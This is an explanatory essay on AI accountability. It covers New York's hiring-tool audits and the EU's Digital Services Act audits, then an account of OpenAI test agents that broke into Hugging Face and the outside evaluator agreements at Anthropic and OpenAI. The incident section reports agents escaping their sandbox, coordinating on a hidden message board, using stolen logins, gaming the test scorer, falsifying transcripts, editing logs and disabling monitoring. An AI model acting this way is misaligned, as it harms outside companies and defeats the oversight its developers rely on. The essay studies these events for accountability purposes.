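Anthropic chooses to audit its own models and decides what to publish about them, but New York City and the European Union require some companies to hire outside auditors and publish the results. New York's Local Law 144 applies to software that employers use to sort job applicants. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to the largest online platforms and search engines, and covers the algorithms they use to recommend posts and remove illegal content.

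### Which hiring tools New York covers

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began to enforce it in July 2023. The law covers automated employment decision tools, meaning software based on machine learning, statistics or AI that substantially assists or replaces human discretion in hiring or promotion. The city's rules narrow this definition. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. An employer that gives a tool's score the same weight as an interview is therefore outside the law.

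An employer with a covered tool must have it audited every year by an independent auditor. Under the city's rules, an auditor is not independent if she helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, works for the employer or the vendor during the audit, or has a financial interest in either. The employer or vendor may still choose and pay her, as companies do with their financial auditors.

The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates in the city that it uses the tool, what the tool assesses, and how to ask for an alternative process or an accommodation. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1,500 a day, so an employer that used an unaudited tool for a year could owe about $550,000.

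### The impact ratio

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group.

Suppose a tool selects 40 of 200 applicants in one group and 30 of 100 in another. The selection rates are 20% and 30%, so the first group's impact ratio is 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If the tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median.

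Local Law 144 sets no passing score. American federal agencies use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group. But an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.67 can publish the figure and keep using the tool. A rejected applicant's lawyer might use the figure in an ordinary discrimination case.

An impact ratio does not account for qualifications, so unlike a test with matched applications, it cannot show whether the tool treats equally good applicants alike. Counting the applicants who score above the median also poorly reflects how employers use scores. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and half of each group scores above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if men have nine of the ten highest scores and the employer interviews only those ten people, it interviews 9%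 of the men and 1% of the women, a ratio of 0.11.

### What the published audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city kept no public register, so they searched the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, from about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. According to an industry report they cite, more than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications, though the law does not cover all such software.

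In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. Every ratio below 0.8 involved race, either alone or combined with sex. The 53% figure is compatible with a seemingly better result from an earlier count by other researchers, in which 96% of 386 ratios from 13 reports were above 0.8. Those reports contained about 30 ratios each. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, a report with 30 of them would have a 70% chance of containing at least one. A vendor could accurately describe such a report by the high share of ratios above 0.8, while a critic could accurately say that it contained a ratio below 0.8.

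The data behind the ratios were often poor. An auditor may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that includes little or no data on its own hiring. If there are too few real applicants, the auditor may use test data instead, as about 16% of the reports did. Some auditors produced the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores favour no group except by luck, so these audits provide no information about the tool. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules largely let the auditor decide how to examine the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

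Many applicants also decline to state their race or sex. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 black applicants, so the ratio of their selection rates is 0.9, and it rejects another 40 applicants who gave no race. If all 40 were black, the rate for black applicants would be 45 / 140, or 32%, and the ratio would fall to 0.64. Some data on race or sex were missing in 83% of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios they could check might be below 0.8 in this worst case, which they accept is unlikely. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others in race and sex, the share fell to 28%.

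### Employers that publish nothing

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search 391 employers' websites for audit reports and notices to candidates, as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

The study cannot show that most employers were breaking the law. An employer may have published nothing because it uses no such tool, because it uses one but has decided that the law does not cover it, or because it is ignoring the law. Whether the law covers a tool depends on how much weight recruiters give its output, which only the employer can know. Anywhere from none to all of the other 373 employers could therefore be violating the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

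The same discretion makes the published ratios unrepresentative. An employer that expects bad results can give the tool's score slightly less weight, conclude that the law no longer applies, and publish nothing. The employers that do publish may well be those with the best results.

Lara Groves and colleagues (2024) examined how the rules came about and interviewed auditors. They found that industry lobbying had helped to narrow the definition of a covered tool and to keep disability, age and pregnancy out of the audits. Auditors said the data they needed were hard to obtain, and worried that the rules' loose wording would let employers choose the most flattering figures.

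If an employer posts no audit online, a regulator can't tell from that alone whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law. The city could reduce this ambiguity by requiring every large employer to file a short statement each year, listing the software it uses in hiring and explaining why any unaudited tool is exempt. Some employers would file false statements, but a regulator could investigate and penalise them.

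### How the city enforced the law

The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, reviewed enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. The responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, relied mainly on complaints. DLA Piper reports that when the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt, who work for a firm that sells the audits the law requires, add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to send the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

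The agency had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, some of which concerned the auditor's independence. The agency had taken the companies from lists compiled at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, so all of them had published an audit and were among the employers most likely to comply.

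The agency responded that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations. This is not very reassuring, because its hotline lost most of the test complaints. The agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it would not study why it received so few complaints, set up a process to look for violations without waiting for complaints, or fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had found. An employer that publishes nothing therefore has little reason to fear the $1,500 fine, and it saves money by skipping the audit.

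### How the Digital Services Act audits work

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, decides which services need an audit by designating platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Dayanc (2026) reports in *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act* that the Commission had designated 28 by the end of August 2026, when it added ChatGPT as a search engine. Under the audit rules, OpenAI will need its first audit report on ChatGPT by about the end of 2027.

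Article 37 of the DSA, which the compliance firm Prighter reproduces in *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires a yearly audit at the company's own expense. Auditors may not charge fees that depend on the result, audit one company for more than ten consecutive years, or have sold it other services on the same matters in the previous 12 months. They can demand data and documents, question staff, and visit premises.

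The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets detailed rules that draw heavily on financial auditing, including its standard of reasonable assurance and its analysis of inherent, control and detection risk. The auditor gives a conclusion of positive, positive with comments, or negative for each of the platform's duties under the DSA, and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

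Some duties are precise, such as keeping a public archive of adverts, while others are very open. Articles 34 and 35 require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include harm to elections, public health and children. To judge compliance, the auditor starts from the platform's own benchmarks. If the platform meets a benchmark but the auditor has remarks about the benchmark itself, the rules prescribe a conclusion of "positive with comments". For example, a platform might meet its target of reviewing reports of illegal content within 72 hours. If the auditor only remarked that 24 hours would be a more appropriate target, she would still have to find the platform compliant.

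The same rules also require auditors to assess whether a platform's measures against systemic risks are effective, which gives them grounds to look beyond the benchmarks. But they have to test the algorithms only if they have reasonable doubts or consider testing necessary.

### Three rounds of reports

The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, published in late 2024. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports KPMG's later count of the conclusions in the first two rounds.

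| | Published in 2024 | Published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports counted | 19 | 21 |
| Reports with a negative overall opinion | 18 | 19 |
| Duties judged positive | 72% | 79% |
| Duties judged positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Duties judged negative | 11% | 6% |

Auditors found few individual breaches, but almost every platform failed overall because a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If an auditor judges 40 duties and each has an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, the chance of a negative overall opinion is 1 − 0.94⁴⁰, or about 92%. The overall opinion hardly distinguishes a platform with one minor fault from a platform with many serious ones.

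Compact treats the fall from 11% to 6% as an improvement in compliance. That may be right, but KPMG is a leading auditor in the process whose results it counted, and the set of platforms had changed. The three shares also add up to 100%, so they appear to leave out duties on which auditors gave no conclusion. If auditors declined to judge more of the doubtful cases, the negative share would fall even if the platforms' conduct stayed the same.

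*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) examines the conclusions on systemic risk in the first 19 audit reports. Most auditors reached a positive conclusion after checking that the platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to a measure against it. For example, the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when to assess the risks of a new feature before launch, but did not say whether any particular feature had needed an assessment. The auditors gave no opinion on systemic risk for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which the Commission was already investigating.

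An industry group to which the large audit firms belong had advised this restraint because the Commission might hold evidence the auditor had not seen. The argument has some merit, since an auditor who lacks a crucial document can be badly wrong. But an auditor can give an opinion on the evidence she has and state its limits. The policy also removes independent scrutiny of the duties that the Commission already suspects have been breached.

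The third round, still incomplete at the start of December 2026, continued the pattern. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that KPMG declined to judge how well TikTok protects children because regulators were looking into it. Deloitte left out seven matters at the online shop Shein for the same reason.

### A critical auditor and its replacement

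The consulting firm FTI, which audited X (formerly Twitter) in the first round, did give opinions on matters under investigation. It was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions on systemic risks. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, moderation and advertising affected those risks. X claimed to have separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but did not produce the assessment when FTI asked for it.

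The DSA lets a platform reject an auditor's recommendations if it explains why. X rejected FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's open investigation, and then hired another firm, BDO. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation, as Albert had expected because BDO belonged to the industry group.

An auditor paid by the platform it audits can still be critical, at least for a while. X's case shows that the rules allow platforms to shop for lenient auditors, but only one other platform, AliExpress, changed auditors in the second round, and it did not end up with a lenient one. KPMG had audited AliExpress in the first round. By the third, its auditor was FTI, which concluded that AliExpress had not shown its measures against illegal and unsafe products to be effective enough. FTI also judged Pornhub's protection of children inadequate two years in a row.

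### Whether the audits led to fines

The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA in December 2025, fining X €120 million for its misleading verification badges and inadequate advertising archive. It had opened the case two years earlier, about a year before the first audit reports, so the audits did not prompt the case. Alaphilippe (2026), who works for a civil society group, writes in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* that the decision relied on X's internal documents and on evidence from such groups.

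The Commission later imposed two larger fines. It fined the online shop Temu €200 million in May 2026 for inadequately assessing its risks, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026). It also fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. It is unclear whether the audits contributed to either decision, but FTI and the Commission found fault with the same part of AliExpress's business.

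The Commission examined problems at Temu that the more procedural audits omit. In preliminary findings in November 2026, it objected that Temu asked sellers for safety test reports on very few products and often did not check the reports it received. It also objected that a trader whose shop Temu had closed could keep selling through other shops on the platform. Checking that Temu had a written policy for punishing traders would not have revealed this.

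### The charge of audit-washing

Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu, in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), warn that a vague or badly designed audit can be worse than none, because it makes a harmful system look respectable. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), Petros Terzis and colleagues predict that traditional audit firms will dominate the EU's new audit market and replace ambitious ways of testing algorithms with their own standard procedures.

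Terzis and colleagues were largely right about who would do the audits and how the auditors would approach systemic risk. There is plenty of evidence for one part of the broader charge, that scrutiny was weak, but less for the other. Some New York audits were based on random numbers, and some EU auditors declined to judge the most serious questions.

There is less evidence that the audits made anyone trust the companies more, though some companies tried to use them that way. Gerchick and colleagues quote a vendor that claimed its audit had ensured its software was "not influenced by any biases". They also describe an auditor that declared tools to have "passed" even when it lacked race or sex data for most applicants, and they found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. Early news stories repeated the claim that the law would make companies prove their software was unbiased, but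 later stories called the law a failure. In the EU, nearly all platforms received a negative opinion, which is hard to advertise. Nobody has tested whether job applicants or users pay attention to the audits.

The audits also gave outsiders information they would not otherwise have had. Gerchick and colleagues could criticise New York's audits in detail because the law made employers publish them, and readers know from FTI's public report that X could not produce its data assessment. This benefit is modest and comes more from publication than from the auditors' conclusions.

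### Proposals for outside auditors

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues recommend auditors who have no contract with the companies they examine. Journalists, academics and campaign groups already do this work, but companies can refuse them data or threaten to sue them. Raji and colleagues propose a national system for reporting harms, so that auditors know where to look, and an oversight board to accredit auditors and help them obtain access. They would also protect auditors from retaliation and require companies to respond to their findings.

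New York has almost none of this. Its hotline could have been a way to report harms if the calls had reached the right agency. The EU has gone further. Platforms must respond to their auditors in writing, and under rules the Commission adopted in July 2025, they must give approved researchers access to some unpublished data. The X decision is encouraging for Raji and colleagues' approach because groups that X had not hired supplied part of the evidence for the fine.

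Outside auditors have their own limits. A campaign group chooses targets that interest its supporters, and a researcher who receives a data set cannot question staff or inspect premises as a hired auditor can. Somebody also has to pay for routine checks that will probably find nothing. The two kinds of auditor could complement each other if hired auditors had to follow up credible findings by outsiders. The EU's rules already encourage this by listing outside reports of a risk as a reason for an auditor to doubt the platform's statements and test further.

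The Commission could use its evaluation of the DSA, which it aims to finish by November 2027, to change the audit system. *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (The Brussels Times, 2026) lists complaint handling and codes of conduct among the topics, but not audits.

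## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach: establishing responsibility from records

After an AI system does damage, someone must work out what happened from the records it left, and a yearly audit is little help with that. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. Both companies had detailed logs, and outside investigators could read much of what the agents wrote while planning the attack. It is now fairly clear what the agents did but less clear why, and California is suing OpenAI over who should be held responsible.

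### How the two companies found the cause

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and ran the AI agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. From 8 July, agents got out of the sandbox, found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and used them to enter Hugging Face's systems. By 13 July they had run their own code on its servers and copied four private code repositories. According to OpenAI's technical report, most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

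Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that it also told law enforcement. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged unusual activity in its research systems, and staff found Hugging Face login details among files that its AI agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that its attacker had taken two of the same logins. Its investigators had also found the address of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its models' role on 21 July.

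The logs also showed earlier warnings. In May, AI agents in training began leaving notes for one another in a shared software service, and the notes grew into a message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and an internal team noticed. A monitoring alert on 27 June led staff to the message board, but the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the service crashed, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. Staff shut the service down and fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July. Agents set up a new message board the next day.

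OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board at the time. It concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". As at Boeing, different employees each knew part of what was happening. The monitoring software raised an alert on 27 June, but people mishandled it.

### What the outside investigators reconstructed

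On 26 August, OpenAI published its 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research, a research organisation that studies AI risks, published a 91-page analysis (Fortune, 2026). The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the AI agents' written reasoning. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they found that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated in its own sandbox, used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

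The AI agents were apparently trying to do well on the test. Within four hours they had found a way to produce the right answer to any task without solving it. But they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would disqualify answers obtained by cheating, so they spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. The reason agents most often gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it.

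IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from their own logs and believed the attacker was looking for solutions to the test. Some AI agents gave that reason, but another reason was more common. A server log can show which files an intruder opened, but investigators have to guess why the intruder opened them.

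The transcripts were not fully reliable either. In more than 96 of them (over 7%), AI agents had deliberately falsified the recorded output. The falsifications that the investigators saw were tests and were easy to spot. AI agents also edited some activity logs, but OpenAI produced the transcripts from a different source, and the investigators saw no sign that anyone had altered it. The agents seemed to be trying to fool the scorer and only rarely to deceive people.

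### The limits of the investigation

Three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days, according to the opening of METR's report, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Working eight hours a day, they would have had 144 hours between them. Reading 70,000 messages at ten seconds each would take 194 hours, not including time to read transcripts.

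The investigators therefore relied on AI models to do much of the reading, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. In one case, an AI agent had used stolen login details to propose a harmful change to Hugging Face's private code under an innocent description. The model that summarised this transcript did not make clear that the act was deceptive. METR had no specific evidence that the model had played down the deception on purpose. But the case was typical of the most serious attempts to deceive people that the investigators found, so they may well have missed others. Their finding that such attempts were rare is therefore less certain than the count of AI agents.

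The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to the AI agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the Hugging Face attack. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. Almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July, although AI agents had used message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Greenblatt says the investigators took no payment and did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI supplied the computing for their analysis, though, worth about $400,000 at its usual prices.

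### Why the AI agents did it

An AI agent's written reasoning is better evidence of its aims than a server log, but it does not explain where those aims came from. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other AI agents, and had also trained it during the weeks when the unauthorised message board was in use. The model may have learned then that breaking out of a sandbox and asking other AI agents for help led to higher scores. The test itself may also have contributed, since the investigators estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be attacked in the intended way.

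To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to rerun the model with one thing changed, for example on a version of the test in which every task is possible. The outside investigators could not do this because OpenAI had shut the model down after the incident, encrypted it and restricted access to it. This was a sensible precaution because the model had just attacked another company, but it limited the investigators to what the model had already written. According to The Decoder, METR had called for companies to open their most serious incidents to this kind of inquiry, including how training produced the motives behind them.

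At least one AI agent refused to join after concluding that the activity was malicious. So the model could recognise the problem in some circumstances, and it would be useful to know what was different about that run.

### Negligence

Hugging Face, or anyone else the AI agents harmed, could argue that OpenAI was negligent in supervising them. A plaintiff would have to show that OpenAI owed it reasonable care, fell short, and thereby caused its loss. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand expressed the test of reasonable care as a formula. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution and

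B < pL,

where B is the cost of the precaution, p the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss.

Suppose that halting the tests for a few weeks would have cost OpenAI $1 million and that a break-in would cost its victims $20 million. OpenAI should then have halted the tests once the chance of a break-in exceeded 5%. Few people would have put the chance that high in April. After 5 July, when staff knew that AI agents had taken control of one of OpenAI's own systems, the chance seems to have been higher than 5%. Dated records are therefore very important in a negligence case, because they show when the risk became apparent and to whom.

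OpenAI has called the incident unprecedented, while California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls it "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Both could be right, since a court would generally ask whether OpenAI could have foreseen this kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. On 13 May an AI agent had already used someone else's exposed Hugging Face login to search for a file. Whether the harm was foreseeable would depend largely on whether anyone at OpenAI noticed that earlier use, or should have.

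OpenAI also writes that the guardrails on its commercial products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. This helps a plaintiff, because it suggests a workable precaution existed. OpenAI had a good reason to remove safeguards that would have stopped the models from attempting the test, but that did not justify omitting software that alerts a person when an AI agent attacks a real company.

A negligence claim could still fail because much of the cost of a break-in is staff time, which is a purely financial loss. California courts often refuse damages for such losses when nobody was injured and no property was damaged.

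### Product liability and agency law

Strict product liability would spare the plaintiff from proving carelessness, but it normally requires a defective product that somebody has put on the market. Two other cases from June 2026 rely on it. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes claims of defective design and failure to warn. Florida's suit over ChatGPT combines strict liability with negligence and public nuisance, PPC Land (2026) reports. OpenAI never sold the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. It sold GPT-5.6 Sol, but the agents used a version without the usual safeguards, and that version accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

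European law has a similar gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the EU's duty to report serious incidents applies only once a developer has placed a model on the market. Yet an internal test can harm outsiders as a product can, and only the developer can prevent that harm. American courts also impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, even when nothing is sold. A plaintiff could argue that testing AI models for hacking ability is such an activity, though this would extend the rule considerably.

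The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as a tool, which cannot legally be an agent. The plaintiff must therefore show that OpenAI itself was at fault. Under agency law, by contrast, employers are responsible for what their employees do on the job, as Boeing was for its pilots, even if the employer forbade it. An employee who broke into another company's files to complete an assignment might well fall under this rule. If courts did extend it to AI agents, they would need to decide what counts as a wrong by software, and whether "intent" in a transcript is intent in the legal sense.

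Criminal law is even harder to apply, because computer-crime statutes generally apply only to a person who meant to gain access. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

### California's case against OpenAI

California opened a formal investigation and then served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November, Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its safeguards, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers a considerable number of people. Neither claim depends on whether OpenAI sold the model or how much Hugging Face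 lost. No court has ruled on either claim.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its AI agents had escaped, and broke its internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These incidents were not necessarily successful attacks. According to the complaint, OpenAI had made 27 of them public by the time of the suit and refused to give details of the rest.

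According to the complaint, OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to OpenAI's report, however, its own monitoring software raised the alarm on 19 July, and OpenAI told Hugging Face about the connection. The two companies' alerts and messages from those days should show which account is correct.

The state also cites an episode on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. An AI agent allegedly escaped its sandbox during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but according to the complaint, the run continued for another two hours before anyone stepped in.

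Bonta wants the court to order safer testing, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. The suit names two OpenAI entities and 100 unidentified "Does", placeholders for people or companies the state may add later. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each entity, the penalties would total $400,000, too little to deter companies in this industry. The court could count violations differently, but the order for safer testing and the loss of profits are likely to matter more.

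According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem and would keep working with Bonta's office. He also said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. That is a fair complaint about selective enforcement but a weaker defence on the merits, because if the labs had identified the problem before July, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the attack.

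### The records an outsider would need

An outsider trying to settle such a case would need at least four kinds of record.

| Record | Who would keep it | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents' instructions, actions, messages and written reasoning | The developer, with a copy that AI agents cannot reach | What happened and the AI agents' apparent aims |
| The model and the test environment, under encryption | The developer | Why it happened, through repeat experiments |
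| Alerts, who read them, and who decided to continue | The developer | Which people should answer for it |
| Server and login records | The company attacked, and any company whose service the AI agents used | Whether the developer's account is accurate |

The third kind was largely missing from the outside investigation. The AI agents left thousands of messages about their plans, but outsiders know about the 27 June decision to let the test continue only from one sentence in OpenAI's report. A court would want to know who made the decision, what that person had seen, and whether they had the authority to stop the test.

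The first warning sign came on 8 May, and OpenAI connected its AI agents to the breach 73 days later. If it had deleted logs after 30 days, those from May would have been gone by then. A year seems a reasonable minimum for keeping all records of tests in which AI agents can run code. If a test set off a serious alert, its records should be kept for at least four years, the time California allows for bringing a claim under its Unfair Competition Law, and longer if a lawsuit is still under way. The model should be kept in encrypted form for the same period, although this creates a risk of theft.

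The developer shouldn't hold the only copy of the records, since it may become the defendant. Arthur Andersen's staff shredded their Enron papers while regulators were still asking questions. AI agents may also interfere with record-keeping. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI disclosed in October that AI agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

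Delangue wants the law to make companies publish what their engineers asked for and what the AI agents did. Full publication would also release working attack methods and other people's passwords. A developer could instead send an outside body a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's logs, a short code that the logs will no longer match if anyone alters them. The outside body would learn nothing about the logs' contents, and if a dispute arose, a court-appointed expert could check the originals against the code. To check whether the logs were complete and truthful when the fingerprint was made, the expert would have to compare them with the records of the company that was attacked.

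## The contracts of outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

A court can order a developer to hand over its records after an AI system has done damage, but an evaluator who wants to examine them beforehand needs the developer's consent, and usually a contract. The contract determines what she can see, whom she can question and what she may publish. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work on their premises, but the two companies' terms were very different.

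### Reports that a developer could block

When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the staff would check only for confidential information, and it says their review did not lead it to change any of its conclusions. METR was free to publish anything that depended only on public information. But OpenAI had a legal right to block its other conclusions about risk, so METR warned that the work was not formal oversight.

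A developer's right to block reports can mislead readers even when every published report is honest. Suppose evaluators write ten reports on a developer, three of them damning, and the developer blocks two of those three. Readers then see one damning report out of eight. Each of the eight can truthfully include a note that the developer did not change the report's conclusions.

METR obtained better terms for a broader study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company provided its most capable internal models, the models' unedited written reasoning, and confidential information about how it used and monitored AI agents. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which confidential details METR could publish. METR then wrote a public report on all four. The companies received a draft a week before publication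 but had no right to approve it.

METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust against security measures. The Hugging Face attack that summer fits this assessment fairly well, since OpenAI could shut the main model down once it realised what had happened.

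METR acknowledged the weaknesses of the arrangement. Any company could withdraw unannounced until it approved the use of its confidential information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth developer took part and left. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. To protect its relationships with the developers, it set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also dropped some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. Any careful auditor would leave out claims she can't defend, but avoiding comparisons is harder to justify, because a regulator or customer would want to know which company had the weakest safeguards.

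### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. The same day, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to follow. Altman promised to give the evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Six days later, Anthropic explained what it meant by such access in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The company wrote that embedded evaluators would observe models during training, follow the company's decisions about how to build and deploy them, and speak directly to employees. They could then check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments and report incidents to the public. Anthropic added that no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they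 should report it.

The negotiations were difficult. Reuters, carried by CNA, reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The details of how a company trained a model may be both valuable to competitors and essential for judging whether the model is safe. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open.

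METR published its own proposal on 14 October and asked developers to allow timely publication and private interviews with staff, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. According to Mother Jones, METR also wrote that evaluators who run experiments on unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

### Anthropic's three tiers

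Anthropic announced its terms the next day. According to CNA, it is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, but they can challenge the redactions publicly. Those in the highest tier have similar publication rights and also get access like an employee's.

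Only METR is in the highest tier. Six of its employees have desks at Anthropic, company computers, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because the same evaluators may also work for its competitors, though Anthropic will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. METR must also keep its other projects separate from the team's work, which even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on something else cannot see.

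SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access afterwards. Accenture's partnership is also at an early stage. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

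Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no shares in the developer they examine. It also wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. The METR agreement is meant to achieve this, but an evaluator in the lowest tier still needs permission to publish, as METR did for its June report on OpenAI's model. Readers therefore learn little from a statement that Anthropic "works with independent evaluators" unless it includes the tier.

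### OpenAI's four agreements

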